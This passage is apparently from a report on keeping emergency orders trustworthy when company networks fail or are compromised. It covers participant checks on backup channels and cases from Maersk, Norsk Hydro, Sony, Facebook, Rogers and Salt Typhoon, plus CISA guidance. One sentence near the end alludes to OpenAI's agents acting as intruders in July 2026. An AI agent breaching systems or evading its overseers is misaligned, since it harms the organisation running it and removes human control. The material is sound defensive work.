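2. She phones the first five people on the numbers on her card and asks them to open the backup channel. She does not describe the incident, in case someone has taken over one of the numbers. Anyone who doubts the call hangs up and rings her back on the number on their own card.

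3. Everyone joins from a tablet, using an account that has no connection to the company login or to a work email address.

4. Before anyone discusses the incident, she reads the whole participant list aloud, including any entry that is only a phone number. Someone who knows each person confirms them by sight or voice, and asks for the code word on their card if anything seems wrong. She removes every entry that nobody can vouch for.

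5. When the team needs another person, a member names them to the group first, phones them on a known number and identifies them when they join. The member who vouched for them also tells the group when they leave.

6. The team keeps its routine work going in the old channels. People still answer tickets and attend the daily meeting, but they discuss the intruder only in the new channel. They don't post a false plan to mislead the intruder, because colleagues outside the team might follow it.

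7. She repeats the check of the participant list each time a call restarts or a new shift takes over. A list that was correct in the morning says little about who is listening at midnight.

8. The team goes back to the old channels only after checking for the ways back in that these groups have used. It looks for applications with permission to read mail, rules that forward mail, administrator accounts that nobody recognises, unfamiliar devices registered for login and unfamiliar login services. Resetting every password would miss all of these.

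The fifth step requires special care with outside helpers. In 2016 the investigator Nick Carr described a case in which the intruder read the victim's email, learned which outside response team was working on the case, and targeted that team as well. The company should therefore phone the firm on a number from a paper contract and ask it to name the people it is sending. Attackers can also get in through a real participant's account. ArmorText's host describes an incident, without naming anyone, in which attackers obtained the login of a victim's outside lawyers. The login also gave access to the lawyers' discussions of every other case on the online service they were using. The host has a commercial interest in the story because his own service competes with services of that kind.

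The head of security wanted the cluster off within ten minutes, and this procedure would take longer. If each call in the second step lasts two minutes, five calls take ten minutes, and the team still has to join and check the list. If the engineers can cut the power as soon as they hear from her, she should give the stop order first, in a form they can verify, and move the discussion afterwards. She should move the discussion first only if the order needs secrecy, either because the shutdown is slow or because the team is still looking for the intruder's other ways in.

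## Maersk and Norsk Hydro: giving orders after the network is gone

Malware disabled most of the usual communication channels at the shipping company Maersk in 2017 and the aluminium producer Norsk Hydro in 2019. Both companies then had difficulty reaching tens of thousands of people with an urgent order, and being believed, without the directories, office computers and printers that normally make an order look official. They had no need to hide the change of channel from an eavesdropper, because everyone could see that the usual channels were down.

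### Maersk's order to shut down

The malware that hit Maersk, NotPetya, spread by itself between Windows computers and encrypted them. It displayed a ransom note, but its purpose was destruction. It reached Maersk through an update to a Ukrainian tax program, which ran on a server in the company's Ukraine office. On 26 June 2017 an administrator logged in to that server, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). When the malware activated the next day, it used the administrator's credentials to cross Maersk's network in seven minutes. It then took about an hour to encrypt the infected machines.

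Adam Banks, who ran Maersk's technology, was at a photo shoot in Copenhagen when his phones rang. The company's operations centre in Britain had noticed that some offices had not started work when they should have, and that people elsewhere were suddenly logging off. Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* reports, from a talk Banks gave in 2025, that he checked for national holidays and unusual weather, decided to shut down the whole network, and then briefed the chief executive.

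That was a drastic order to give on such evidence. Fraud Conference News' *Implementing the Lessons Learned From Maersk's Major Cyberattack* reports that Maersk's ships make 50,000 port calls a year, or about one every ten minutes. A mistaken shutdown would have been very expensive, but waiting for better evidence would have been worse, since Maersk took several hours to identify what was attacking it.

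The order had to reach offices around the world as communications failed. Maersk's desk phones ran over the network that Banks was switching off. He said in Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief* that the malware also destroyed all of the company's printing. Banks did not explain in either talk how the order got to each desk. With the desk phones and printers gone, it must have travelled mostly by mobile phone between offices and by word of mouth inside them.

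Turning off every computer took more than two hours, according to a Wired report cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec19 Interview*, while Banks said in 2025 that the shutdown took six to eight hours. The two figures may cover different tasks, such as unplugging the office computers and closing down the last server. By either account, much of the work came after the hour in which the malware did its damage. Copenhagen was the first office Maersk took offline. When Banks sent a support team through the building afterwards, only eight of its 3,492 computers worked.

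The reported times conflict, so they don't show how much sooner the order would have had to come. Banks recalled that everyone had left the Copenhagen office by 11:00. Idaho National Laboratory puts the start of the attack at about 11:00 Copenhagen time, but also cites Microsoft data that points to about 12:30.

The order to unplug computers was most useful to people whose computers still seemed to work, but they had the least reason to believe it. NotPetya restarted computers and showed a fake Windows disk repair screen, which Idaho National Laboratory interprets as a way to buy time. An employee who believed the screen had a good reason to ignore a colleague telling her to cut the power, because doing so during a real repair can damage files. Nobody needed persuading once the ransom note appeared on every screen in the room, but by then there was little left to save.

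Maersk has since automated this first step. Its systems disconnect a device that behaves suspiciously, and staff talk to the owner afterwards. Banks credits this with limiting a later attack by related malware to a single computer in Russia. Automatic disconnection is probably the only response fast enough for malware that spreads in seven minutes. It would help much less against an intruder who controls the disconnection software.

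### WhatsApp and a sheet of A4

After ordering the shutdown, Banks sent his assistant to write phone numbers on a sheet of A4 paper, presumably because he had no printed list. He also sent a few security analysts to a nearby café to find out whether someone was targeting Maersk specifically. The possibilities he considered included environmental activists and a government wanting to disrupt the US military, Maersk's largest customer.

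Maersk staff set up WhatsApp groups within minutes, chief information security officer Andy Powell told a 2019 conference (Riviera, *Maersk’s chief information security officer shares how the company changed*). Executives used WhatsApp to manage the crisis, according to TradeWinds, and the company later used it to keep employees up to date. Other NotPetya victims did much the same. Employees at the food company Mondelez worked with mobile phones, text messages and personal email, TechCentral reported.

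The first groups at Maersk probably grew out of numbers that people had saved on their own phones. Together these numbers amounted to an unplanned company directory, which the malware could not reach because it was spread across thousands of private devices. But the directory had gaps. A manager in Copenhagen would have had her own team's numbers, but perhaps not the number of anyone at a terminal in another country.

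It also provided a simple check on who was sending a message. If the message comes from a number the recipient saved months ago, the sender must at least have access to that contact's phone or account. A message from an unknown number is almost no evidence of who sent it, since anyone can put a colleague's name and photograph on a new account. A group of eight people who already have each other's numbers is therefore fairly safe. If it grows to 200 in an afternoon, most members won't recognise most of the numbers, and an intruder's would not stand out.

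Maersk seems to have escaped this problem because NotPetya ran by itself. In their talks, Maersk's managers don't mention anyone listening to the response or posting false orders, although Banks could not have known that in the first hours. WhatsApp restored contact quickly, but the attack did not test whether it would have kept out the kind of intruder who joins crisis calls. Powell said that parts of the company's contingency plans now rely on such tools.

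### What Maersk had to rebuild

The attack destroyed about 49,000 laptops and 3,500 of 6,200 servers, by Banks's count. All 1,200 of the company's applications were inaccessible, and about 1,000 could not be recovered. Cranes or gates had problems at 17 port terminals.

Maersk also lost its working copies of Active Directory, which held its user accounts. One copy survived because a 48-hour power cut in Lagos had taken the server offline before the malware arrived. The local administrator removed the hard drive, and the company jet collected him and the drive. Banks estimates that this saved as much as four weeks. Until the directory was restored, Maersk had no reliable way to check a login, so it could not have used its own accounts to prove who had sent an order.

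Maersk distributed the replacement settings for its laptops on more than 2,000 USB sticks. Lewis Woodcock, its head of cyber security operations, recalled that he and his colleagues bought every stick within 25 miles of their office in Britain. Attackers also use USB sticks to deliver malware, so an employee who received one in the post with instructions to plug it into a company computer would have been right to refuse. But Maersk sent much of the software to its local offices over the networks of Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte, and people there copied it on to sticks. It also trained sales and support teams to set up the machines, so in many offices a known colleague could have handed over the stick or done the installation.

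Powell said systems were running again in nine days. Restoring all global applications took two weeks and rebuilding all the laptops took four weeks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#GartnerSEC*. Banks has said the business was not fully back online for three months.

Estimates of the cost to Maersk have risen over time. In August 2017, while the company was still counting its losses, the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* put them at up to $300 million. Maersk's annual report gave a range of $250 million to $300 million, according to FreshPlaza's *Maersk experiences increasing turnover on growing container market*. Banks gave $350 million in 2019 and $700 million in 2025, and the later figure excludes lost revenue. The annual report is the safest source because the company was accountable to its investors for that figure.

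### Norsk Hydro's notice at the door

Hydro's IT department noticed unusual activity on its servers around midnight on 18 March 2019, according to Radio Canada International's *Norwegian aluminium giant Norsk Hydro hit by ransomware attack* (2019). The cause was LockerGoga, ransomware that encrypted data, disabled computers' network connections, and changed login details, according to the US government-funded *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022). Staff therefore could not receive orders on an infected computer or log in to read them.

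The attack on Hydro affected 32,000 employees and operations in 40 countries. Hydro first shut down all network links and servers, according to the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*, an interview with two of the executives who were woken that night. The company isolated its plants and switched to manual operation where it could. By the time most people in Oslo came to work, they needed to be told "don't switch anything on".

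One of the first things Hydro did was put up a warning at the main entrance of its headquarters, telling staff not to connect devices to the network or turn on anything already connected to it. Halvor Molland, who was in charge of communications, recalled that somebody had to write it by hand because nobody could use a printer.

A notice at a door works well when people have yet to arrive, because they read it before they reach a computer. It would have been of little use at Maersk, where the attack came in the middle of a working day in Europe. Even at Hydro, it missed anyone working from home or already inside on a night shift. It also did nothing for plants in other countries unless someone there put up a notice too, and midnight in Oslo was early evening on the east coast of the United States.

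Hydro reported the attack to the police by text message because it had no internet access. It updated employees through WhatsApp groups and a staff news app. Email still worked on phones and tablets, the chief financial officer, Eivind Kallevik, said at a press conference that day. But the people restoring the systems knew that the attackers still had access to the systems, so email may not have been private. They also assumed that the attackers were following the news, and the company held some details back.

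Hydro was otherwise very open. It issued a stock market statement and a press release early in the morning, and held a live webcast while its website was down, as Power Magazine reported. So an employee who doubted the notice could compare it with what the company was telling investors and journalists.

Kallevik said it was impossible to tell whether all the computers were off. Maersk could send a team through one building to count them, but Hydro would have needed somebody to do that at every site in 40 countries and report back over a working channel.

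The order to switch to manual operation was also harder to follow than the order to leave computers off. Most factories could continue for a while because their machinery was not directly connected to the main IT platform. But some machines had been automatic for so long that nobody on the staff had ever run them by hand, and retired workers came back to help. Molland compared the experience in most of the company to doing without computers and mobile phones for six to eight weeks. Documented losses exceeded 800 million Norwegian kroner.

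### Sony's phone tree

In late November 2014, malware erased computers at the film studio Sony Pictures and knocked out its email and voicemail. News of the attack spread by text and phone call, according to The Register's *Stale pizza, backup BlackBerrys, payroll panic* (2014). Executives set up a phone tree, in which each person called then calls several others. They also used personal mobile phones, Gmail accounts and old company BlackBerrys that ran on a different server, according to The Daily Beast's *Sony Used Phone Tree During Hack* (2014). MobileSyrup reported that the BlackBerrys had been lying in a basement.

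In a phone tree, each call can come from someone the recipient knows, so the recipient can be fairly sure who is calling but less sure that the message is right. If an executive near the top misunderstands the order, or a forger deceives him, dozens of honest people will pass on the mistake to colleagues who recognise their voices. The people at the top may also know little about the attack at first. Sony's chief executive, Michael Lynton, needed more than a day to grasp how severe the attack on his company was, according to Fox 13 Seattle's *Crippling hack forced Sony to use old BlackBerrys*.

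Sony's employees also had less information they could use to verify a caller's identity, because the attackers had stolen salaries, Social Security numbers and internal documents. A caller who knew what an employee earned might have learned it from the stolen files.

For a small group, the BlackBerrys could have been a better channel than the phone tree. If a manager hands each executive a handset in person and notes who has which one, a message from one handset to another is fairly good evidence of who sent it. The reports on Sony don't describe how it distributed the BlackBerrys.

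### What a face, a notice or a message proves

None of the accounts of these attacks describes a forged order, or an employee refusing a real one. Employees seem to have believed the orders mainly because the emergency was obvious. An obvious emergency is a reason to believe an order to leave computers off, but not a reason to believe every order that arrives during it. A forger could use a real attack as the excuse for a false request.

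A stranger who walks into an office and orders everyone to unplug their machines has proved only that he could get in. A badge and a confident manner would probably fool people in a company the size of Maersk, where nobody knows more than a fraction of the staff. Maersk's entry gates were also out of action, so being inside the building was weaker evidence than usual that someone belonged there. Anyone who gives the order in person takes a risk, since people can question him and remember his face, but this deters an outsider working from another country more than it deters a dishonest employee.

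A familiar colleague is much harder to imitate face to face, but her presence only confirms who is passing on the order, not who issued it. Suppose an intruder phones an engineer, claims to be from head office and tells him to have everyone reset their passwords on a website. The engineer walks round the floor and tells 20 people, who all know and trust him. They can ask who told him and then check with that person, but this takes time, and few people will do it while their screens are going dark.

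A familiar sender's name does little to prove that a written message is genuine. The ransomware got into Hydro when an employee opened an email attachment from somebody he knew well and was expecting to hear from. Hydro's security chief, Torstein Gimnes Are, said there was no point in blaming the employee.

A notice at the entrance proves only that whoever posted it could reach the door. A logo adds almost nothing, because anyone can copy one, and a handwritten notice has no logo. The notice's location is better evidence, because guards and managers walk past a staffed entrance all morning and a false notice there would probably not stay up for long. The first person to arrive can't rely on this, and neither can anyone who sees only a photograph of the notice in a chat group, because the photograph could have been taken at any door on any day and the text could have been altered.

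If Hydro's warning had been a prank, the first people to arrive would have lost only the few minutes it took somebody to ask at reception. Staff can check any notice at the door with reception, as long as someone has told the receptionist what the real order is.

A public webcast is better evidence of a real emergency than a notice is, because a press conference with reporters in the room would be hard to fake. Maersk and Hydro both used public statements to explain the situation, which is safer than using them for detailed instructions, because attackers can see them too. Openness also brought Maersk practical help. Banks said that port authorities, knowing what had happened, let the company move goods for four weeks without customs clearance and file the paperwork later.

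### What was ready and what was missing

Hydro was better prepared than Maersk. It had practised for a cyberattack, had detailed plans and could mobilise quickly, though Molland admitted that it had not imagined anything on this scale. Maersk's crisis plan was built around individual assets, and Banks abandoned it for a method from banking, in which senior executives make decisions for the whole company around the clock. Maersk had no plan for the "global destruction of all our IT capability", he said. Its plan for continuing business had been merged with its plan for restoring technology, so nobody had needed to work out how to operate without any technology.

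| Company | Ready beforehand | Improvised | Missing when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maersk | Crisis plan for individual assets, data backups | WhatsApp groups, handwritten phone list, USB sticks | Shared files, index of the backups, working accounts |
| Norsk Hydro | Drills, detailed plans, separate backup system | Handwritten notice, WhatsApp groups, staff news app | Customer lists, order books |
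| Sony Pictures | None reported | Phone tree, Gmail, old BlackBerrys | Email, voicemail, normal payroll |

Some of the missing records were needed to use what the companies still had. Maersk had backups of its data, but the index that listed them was on an infected server. It had employees with working mobile phones, but Banks needed someone to write out their numbers. Hydro's factories could still make products, but staff did not know who had ordered them and searched wastepaper baskets for printouts with customer details.

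Hydro's plant at Lichtervelde in Belgium kept running more or less as normal because its sales manager, who distrusted the IT system, printed out all the orders every Monday morning and put them in a ring binder. Nobody reports that Maersk or Hydro had done the same with emergency phone numbers. A list printed each Monday would be at most a week out of date, but it would have to be kept secure because a forger could use it to learn whom to call and whom to imitate.

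## Facebook and Rogers: backups that failed with the main network

Maersk and Hydro could fall back on mobile phones because the malware had not touched the phone networks. Facebook in 2021 and the Canadian phone and internet company Rogers in 2022 had less to fall back on. Each accidentally took down its own network during planned work, along with much of what it needed for the repair. Neither company blamed an intruder, so these cases test only whether a message can get through.

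### Facebook's maintenance command

Facebook's data centres exchange traffic over a private network called the backbone. On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, staff ran a command to check the backbone's available capacity. The command instead took down every connection in the backbone (Facebook, 2021). An auditing tool should have blocked the command, but the tool had a bug.

A safety rule then caused a second failure. The smaller sites that connect the backbone to the rest of the internet also run Facebook's DNS servers, which turn names such as facebook.com into the numerical addresses of machines. Each site announces to other networks how to reach its DNS servers, and withdraws the announcement if it loses contact with the data centres. This is useful when one site has a bad connection, because traffic can go to another. On 4 October, every site lost contact at once and withdrew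 its announcement, so nobody could reach the DNS servers even though they were still running.

Facebook's apps would have been down even if DNS had kept working, because the data centres behind them were cut off. But the loss of DNS broke many of the internal tools engineers use to investigate outages.

Facebook's separate, out-of-band access to its data centres' networks was also down. The company has not said why. The separate access might have relied on DNS, the same cables or the company login, and each would need a different fix.

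### Getting through the doors

Facebook had to send engineers to the data centres, where its own security slowed them down. The buildings are hard to enter, and the routers are hard to modify even with physical access. Activating the procedures that let people in and allowed them to work on the machines took extra time. The engineers could not confirm the cause and restore the backbone until this was done.

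Facebook's account gives the order of events but no clock times. In *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, a conference talk, Facebook engineer Richard (2022) puts the outage at about six hours. ThousandEyes, which measures networks from outside, counted more than seven. They may have considered the service restored at different points, since Facebook brought traffic back gradually. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden rise could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes.

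Facebook's staff knew how to manage the restart because they had practised it in "storm" drills, in which the company switches off a service, a data centre or a whole region. It had never simulated the loss of the entire backbone, and its response to that loss went badly.

Facebook considers slow entry an acceptable tradeoff for better security on ordinary days. This is reasonable for a rare repair but harder to accept for a stop order, because an engineer sent to cut a cluster's power by hand has to get through the same kind of doors. If the cluster must be off within ten minutes, someone with permission to enter needs to be on site already, and the guards need a way to admit that person when the badge system is down.

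### Rogers' deleted filter

Rogers' mobile network and its home and business network shared one core, the central routers that pass traffic between all the other parts. At 4:43 a.m. on 8 July 2022, staff tidying up configuration files deleted a filter from the routers that feed the core. According to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for the Canadian telecoms regulator, the filter had been keeping an excessive amount of routing information out of the core. The core routers had no limit on how much they would accept, and they crashed within minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service.

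The deletion was part of the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. Rogers first rated the upgrade high risk, but its formula lowered the rating as earlier phases succeeded. By the sixth phase the rating was "low", so staff did not have to test the change in a laboratory or get approval from higher up. The earlier successes were weak evidence that this change was safe, because it altered a different part of the configuration.

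Engineers normally control and repair distant routers over a management network. Rogers' management network ran over its core network, so it failed when the core routers did. The network operations centre also had no backup connection through another carrier. Like Facebook, Rogers had to send people to the equipment.

### Five hours to send out SIM cards

Rogers' staff also used the company's own phone and internet services to talk to each other. Rogers correctly put the outage in its most serious category, which requires a fully staffed emergency operations centre. But the people who should have staffed it were hard to call, because most were on the failed network and only a few had SIM cards from other carriers. Rogers obtained more of these cards and sent people out with them close to five hours after the outage began.

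| Time on 8 July (Eastern) | Since the deletion | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 4:43 | 0:00 | Staff delete the filter |
| 4:58 | 0:15 | The core routers can no longer process traffic |
| 5:30 | 0:47 | The incident manager starts a conference call |
| 6:00 | 1:17 | The chief technology officer contacts two rival carriers, Bell and TELUS |
| About 6:50 | 2:07 | Staff reach the network operations centre |
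| 8:39 | 3:56 | Rogers notifies the companies that carry emergency calls |
| 8:54 | 4:11 | Rogers posts its first message to customers |
| About 9:40 | Nearly 5 hours | Rogers sends other carriers' SIM cards to remote sites |
| About 18:45 | About 14 hours | Engineers identify the cause |

The lack of phones caused only part of the 14-hour delay. At first, engineers could not get the error logs from the failed routers. Rogers had also made several changes that night, two of which looked like possible causes, and technicians concentrated on the core routers when the fault was in the routers feeding them. Xona Partners do not say how much of the delay each problem caused. More SIM cards would have helped the engineers compare notes, but an independent management network would probably have saved more time, because they could have used it to get the logs.

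A lack of channels also does not fully explain why the warning about emergency calls took almost four hours. Rogers' chief technology officer had contacted Bell and TELUS, which both carry emergency calls, at 6:00. Some channel to them was therefore working more than two and a half hours before Rogers asked them to alert the emergency call centres. Rogers argued that its operations centre had no connection, but Xona Partners point out that the notice did not have to come from there. They recommend giving such jobs to named people who are not also fixing the fault.

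Rogers' customers had trouble reaching emergency services partly because its radio masts kept working when other parts of the network failed. Many phones therefore stayed connected to Rogers and did not switch to another carrier for the call. Taking out the SIM card could have helped, but Rogers did not tell people this. An office chat program can cause a similar problem if it appears connected but is not delivering messages. It is safer to set a time limit for acknowledging an emergency order in advance. If the engineers have not acknowledged the order within, say, two minutes, the sender moves to the next channel without waiting to find out what is wrong with the first.

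### What Rogers changed

Rogers has since built a separate management network, connected its operations centre through other carriers and given everyone on its incident and crisis teams a backup means of communication. It also decided to give the mobile network its own core. Rogers' *Responses to new RFIs* (2022), a filing to the regulator, the CRTC, put the capital cost of that separation at $261 million, up from an earlier $250 million and excluding running costs. The separation was unfinished when Xona Partners wrote their assessment. The CRTC's *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (2024) told the company that its measures had addressed the cause of the outage.

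The separate core is mainly for customers. To give orders to its own staff, Rogers needed to hand out other carriers' SIM cards beforehand. Such a backup works partly because few people use it, and other networks could easily carry a few hundred extra phones. Twelve Canadian telecoms companies agreed in September 2022 to help each other in major outages, including by carrying each other's emergency calls, but Xona Partners doubt that the other carriers could have absorbed more than 10 million Rogers subscribers.

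Rogers had held incident drills before July 2022, but they had not revealed that staff had no other way to communicate if the network failed, or that the operations centre had no backup connection. Presumably participants could still use their phones during the drills.

### How to trace a shared dependency

At Rogers, the customers' service, the repair network and the staff's phones all depended on the same network core. At Facebook, the apps and many of the tools for repairing them needed DNS. Counting channels would not have exposed either problem. A Rogers manager could have listed a mobile phone, home internet, an office line and remote access as four ways to reach an engineer, although all four could depend on the same core. A Rogers customer who kept a spare phone from Fido, a brand that Rogers owns, would have lost service on both phones.

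A better method is to follow each channel from sender to recipient, list everything it needs, and look for anything that appears on more than one list. The head of security in the earlier example could do this for three channels, checking each against seven components, including the identity provider (the service that checks logins) and device management (software that lets a company configure, lock or wipe its phones and laptops).

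| Component | Company chat | Desk phone | Text message to work mobiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Office supply | Office supply | Phone battery, carrier's masts |
| Carrier | Carrier A | Carrier A | Carrier A |
| Identity provider | Company login | Company login | None |
| Name lookup | Company DNS | Company DNS | Carrier's own systems |
| Device management | Company system | Company system | Company system |
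| Contact list | Company directory | Company directory | Company directory |
| Building access | None from home | Door badge | None |

All three channels use the same carrier, device management system and directory, so an outage at carrier A or an intruder who wiped every device would stop all of them. Text messages looked like a good backup because they need neither the company login nor its DNS. She could remove these shared dependencies by giving the core team printed cards of phone numbers and phones that use another carrier and are not managed by the company's software.

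The first supplier she writes down may depend on another one. Carrier B, for example, may rent part of its network from carrier A, as some of Rogers' competitors did from Rogers. *CI Fortify – Advice for isolating vital systems*, a guide that the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) wrote with agencies in other countries, lists shared services that are easy to overlook, including storage, backups, digital certificates and clocks. Some login codes change every 30 seconds, so a server whose clock is a few minutes out may reject the right code.

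The trace also has to include the steps before and after the message. The head of security may need a colleague's approval to send the order. The engineer then needs a way to check the order and carry it out, and either step could depend on the company login or on getting through a locked door. At Facebook, engineers would not have got into the data centres any sooner if they had all had working phone lines.

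Communication channels inevitably share some risks, such as a fire that destroys two phones in the same building. For each failure it is preparing for, the organisation needs at least one channel that would survive, though this may be a different channel each time. A radio in the machine room would work during an outage at a phone carrier but would not reach an engineer at home. If two channels share a component, the chance of losing both is much higher than multiplying their separate failure rates would suggest.

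Only a test can show whether the table is right. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends disconnecting all vital systems together, because testing one or a few may not reveal every dependency. The same applies to communication channels. A team that switches off chat on Monday and the phones on Tuesday can pass both tests because the other channel still works each time. *Avoid “PR Spin” in IT/OT Outages, CISA Advises* (Alger, 2026) quotes Denis Calderone, a security consultant who starts his clients' drills by taking away email, Teams and the public status page together. He says most organisations "completely fall apart" at that point. Calderone sells such exercises, but the Rogers outage gives some support to his claim.

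### CI Fortify and the 2026 outage guidance

CISA launched CI Fortify in May 2026 to prepare critical services for a conflict in which foreign hackers try to disrupt them. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* lists water, energy, transport and communications among the sectors covered. Route Fifty's *CISA unveils CI Fortify to help secure critical infrastructure during conflicts* (2026) reports that CISA wants operators to assume that phone companies, internet providers and suppliers will be unreliable during the conflict, and that attackers will already have some access to the networks that run their machinery. An operator that plans on this basis cannot rely on WhatsApp groups as Maersk did. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA also wants operators to ask their vendors about communications dependencies and possible workarounds.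 The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) notes that CI Fortify is not binding, but expects companies to find it hard to ignore after an incident.

The joint guide, which CISA (2026) announced on 28 July, explains how to disconnect vital machinery from every other network and keep it running. It asks operators to:

- set up emergency communication in advance, both for their own staff and for any outside companies they still depend on
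- record routine and emergency contacts for every organisation whose network connects to theirs
- keep a secure paper copy of the isolation plan
- treat every carrier's service as "untrusted and potentially hostile", and encrypt what passes over it with a dedicated device

A carrier can still fail to deliver an encrypted message, so the Australian Cyber Security Centre also tells operators to work out how an outage on these links would affect them and to consider an emergency plan for staying connected.

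Disconnecting can cut off the people who need to receive the next order. The guide's example is a fictitious electricity company that isolates itself in five steps. The first step blocks remote workers from the control systems, so an engineer at home may still hear an order by phone but can no longer carry it out. By the fifth step, nothing connects the vital systems to any other network. Before the first step, the company should decide how it will send the order to reconnect, and it should tell staff how that order will arrive when it gives the order to isolate.

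CISA's *Communicating Under Pressure* (2026), published on 2 September with the FBI and agencies from four other countries, is mostly about how service providers should inform customers during an outage. It also advises providers to keep contact lists up to date and to set up and regularly test backup methods such as spare email, text messages, phone trees, radios and conference bridges. This advice covers times when primary systems are "degraded or compromised", but doesn't specify which systems. It does not tell organisations to assume their own telecommunications may fail, although Calderone claims it does so explicitly. He may have been thinking of CI Fortify, which does make that assumption.

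Most of the backups suggested in the September advice need a phone company or an internet connection. On the morning of 8 July 2022, Rogers' staff could not have used text messages, a phone tree or a conference bridge from phones that had only a Rogers SIM. Two-way radios that did not use Rogers' network would have worked. CISA and its partners do not explain how to check a backup for shared dependencies, so a provider could adopt several of the suggestions and lose them all at once.

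CISA recommends naming an incident lead and setting approval paths in advance. John Strand, a security company owner whom Alger also quotes, wants plans to go further and state who may shut off network access, as NIST also advises, and to protect that person from blame afterwards. In his experience, the decision often passes from one manager to the next until it reaches somebody senior enough, while the intruder keeps working. An approver can also be a shared dependency. If only the chief executive may order a shutdown, the order has to wait until someone can reach her, even if several channels to the engineers still work.

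## When the replacement channel is the weak point

Rogers' staff could have kept talking during the 2022 outage if they had all carried SIM cards from another carrier. That precaution helps much less against an intruder who is inside several carriers. By the end of 2024, US officials had counted nine American phone and internet companies that a hacking group known as Salt Typhoon had broken into. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) names Verizon, AT&T and Lumen among them. US officials say the group works for the Chinese state, which China denies.

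### What an intruder in a phone carrier can obtain

In November 2024 the FBI and CISA said that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, which show who called whom and when. They had also got into the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information that police and other agencies had requested under court orders. The private communications included some targets' live phone calls, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

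The Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025) cites press reports that the hackers may have targeted the systems carriers use for court-approved wiretaps. Such a system would be useful to an attacker because it is designed to copy chosen people's calls without their knowledge.

Anne Neuberger, a White House security adviser, said the hackers could "geolocate millions of individuals" and "record phone calls at will", Vicens reported for Reuters in *US adds 9th telcom to list of companies hacked*. The hackers seem to have listened to far fewer people than they could have. Tucker (2024) reports in *Chinese hacking campaign hit a 9th U.S. telecom firm, White House says* that officials believe they first worked out who owned each phone and then spied on the calls and texts of government targets.

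Ordinary calls and text messages are not end-to-end encrypted, so whoever controls the carrier's equipment can listen to the calls and read the texts. Call records alone could reveal that the organisation is responding. If the head of security phones five engineers between 03:00 and 03:10, an intruder who sees only the records can guess that she has found something.

Some attackers may not need to break into a carrier. Gallagher describes a June 2022 report for CISA, which warned that US phone networks "can be readily compromised from anywhere in the world". One weakness it identified was in SS7, an old set of rules that carriers use to exchange information about calls and texts. A former official told Gallagher that Salt Typhoon used SS7 for early scouting, but not to get into the carriers. CISA withheld the report for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that publishing it would have given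 Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the hacks. His claim is hard to judge because the hackers got in by another route.

It is also unclear whether the carriers are safe now. AT&T and Verizon say they are, but Senator Maria Cantwell complained in February 2026 that both had refused to release the security reviews they cited as support. Broadband Breakfast's *Cantwell Says AT&T, Verizon Blocked Salt Typhoon Inquiry* (2026) adds that the US communications regulator had by then replaced its new security rule for carriers with voluntary agreements.

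If an organisation switches from email to the phone, the same intruder could have access to both. ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system* cites a Financial Times report that Salt Typhoon is thought to have compromised email accounts of congressional committee staff. A source told the newspaper it was unclear whether the group had fully accessed the messages.

Foreign intelligence services are less interested in most companies than in a presidential campaign, though a company that supplies the military or builds advanced AI may be an exception. The risk also depends on who or what is under suspicion. OpenAI does not report that its agents reached a phone carrier in July 2026, so they probably could not have listened to an ordinary call.

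Even a likely target can send a stop order by ordinary phone, since an order that the engineers carry out at once hardly needs secrecy. The FBI and CISA describe theft and eavesdropping but do not report that the hackers blocked or altered calls. The head of security should not, however, use an ordinary call to discuss which of the intruder's footholds her team has found.

### CISA's advice on mobile phones

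CISA's *Mobile Communications Best Practice Guidance* (2024), which the agency published that December, is mainly for senior officials and politicians. It tells them to assume that someone may intercept or manipulate anything they send from a phone, whether the phone is private or government-issued. Its advice includes:

- using only end-to-end encrypted apps, such as Signal, for messages and calls
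- turning off the iPhone setting that sends an ordinary text when Apple's encrypted iMessage is unavailable
- replacing login codes that arrive by text with a physical security key or a passkey (a credential stored on the device)
- setting a PIN with the carrier, which makes it harder for a caller to have the number moved to another SIM card
- checking for updates every week

Without the iPhone setting, a phone can automatically send an order over a channel that an intruder can read. An intruder who can read texts at the carrier may also be able to use texted login codes to get into accounts that have nothing to do with the phone network.

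CISA lists Microsoft Teams, Google Workspace, Slack and WebEx as secure platforms that an organisation may already have. The Department of Homeland Security reportedly told its staff to prefer Teams and be cautious with calls and texts (Biometric Update, *Salt Typhoon hacks expose US telecom; government steps up response*). This advice makes sense when the phone carrier may be compromised. If the organisation's login system may be compromised instead, the same advice sends people back to the in-band channel when they would be safer on the phone. An emergency plan therefore has to state which kind of compromise each fallback is for.

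By the time CISA updated the guidance in November 2025, attackers were targeting the encrypted apps themselves. Captain Compliance's *CISA's Fresh Mobile Security Playbook*, a vendor's summary, reports that the new version also advises people to verify chat groups through another channel and regularly remove linked devices.

### What end-to-end encryption leaves exposed

With end-to-end encryption, the sender's phone scrambles each message before it leaves, and only the devices in the conversation hold the keys to unscramble it. The carrier and the company that runs the app pass on text they cannot read. They may still see who is talking to whom and when, so CISA advises checking how much of this information an app collects and stores.

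The "ends" in end-to-end encryption are devices. The encryption no longer protects a message once a device has unscrambled it, so spyware on an engineer's phone can read what the engineer reads. In November 2025 CISA warned of attacks on users of messaging apps, including "zero-click" exploits, which need no action from the victim (summarised in Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2025). Telling staff not to open suspicious links does not stop these exploits. Prompt updates help, and so does the iPhone's Lockdown Mode, which switches off features that attackers often exploit.

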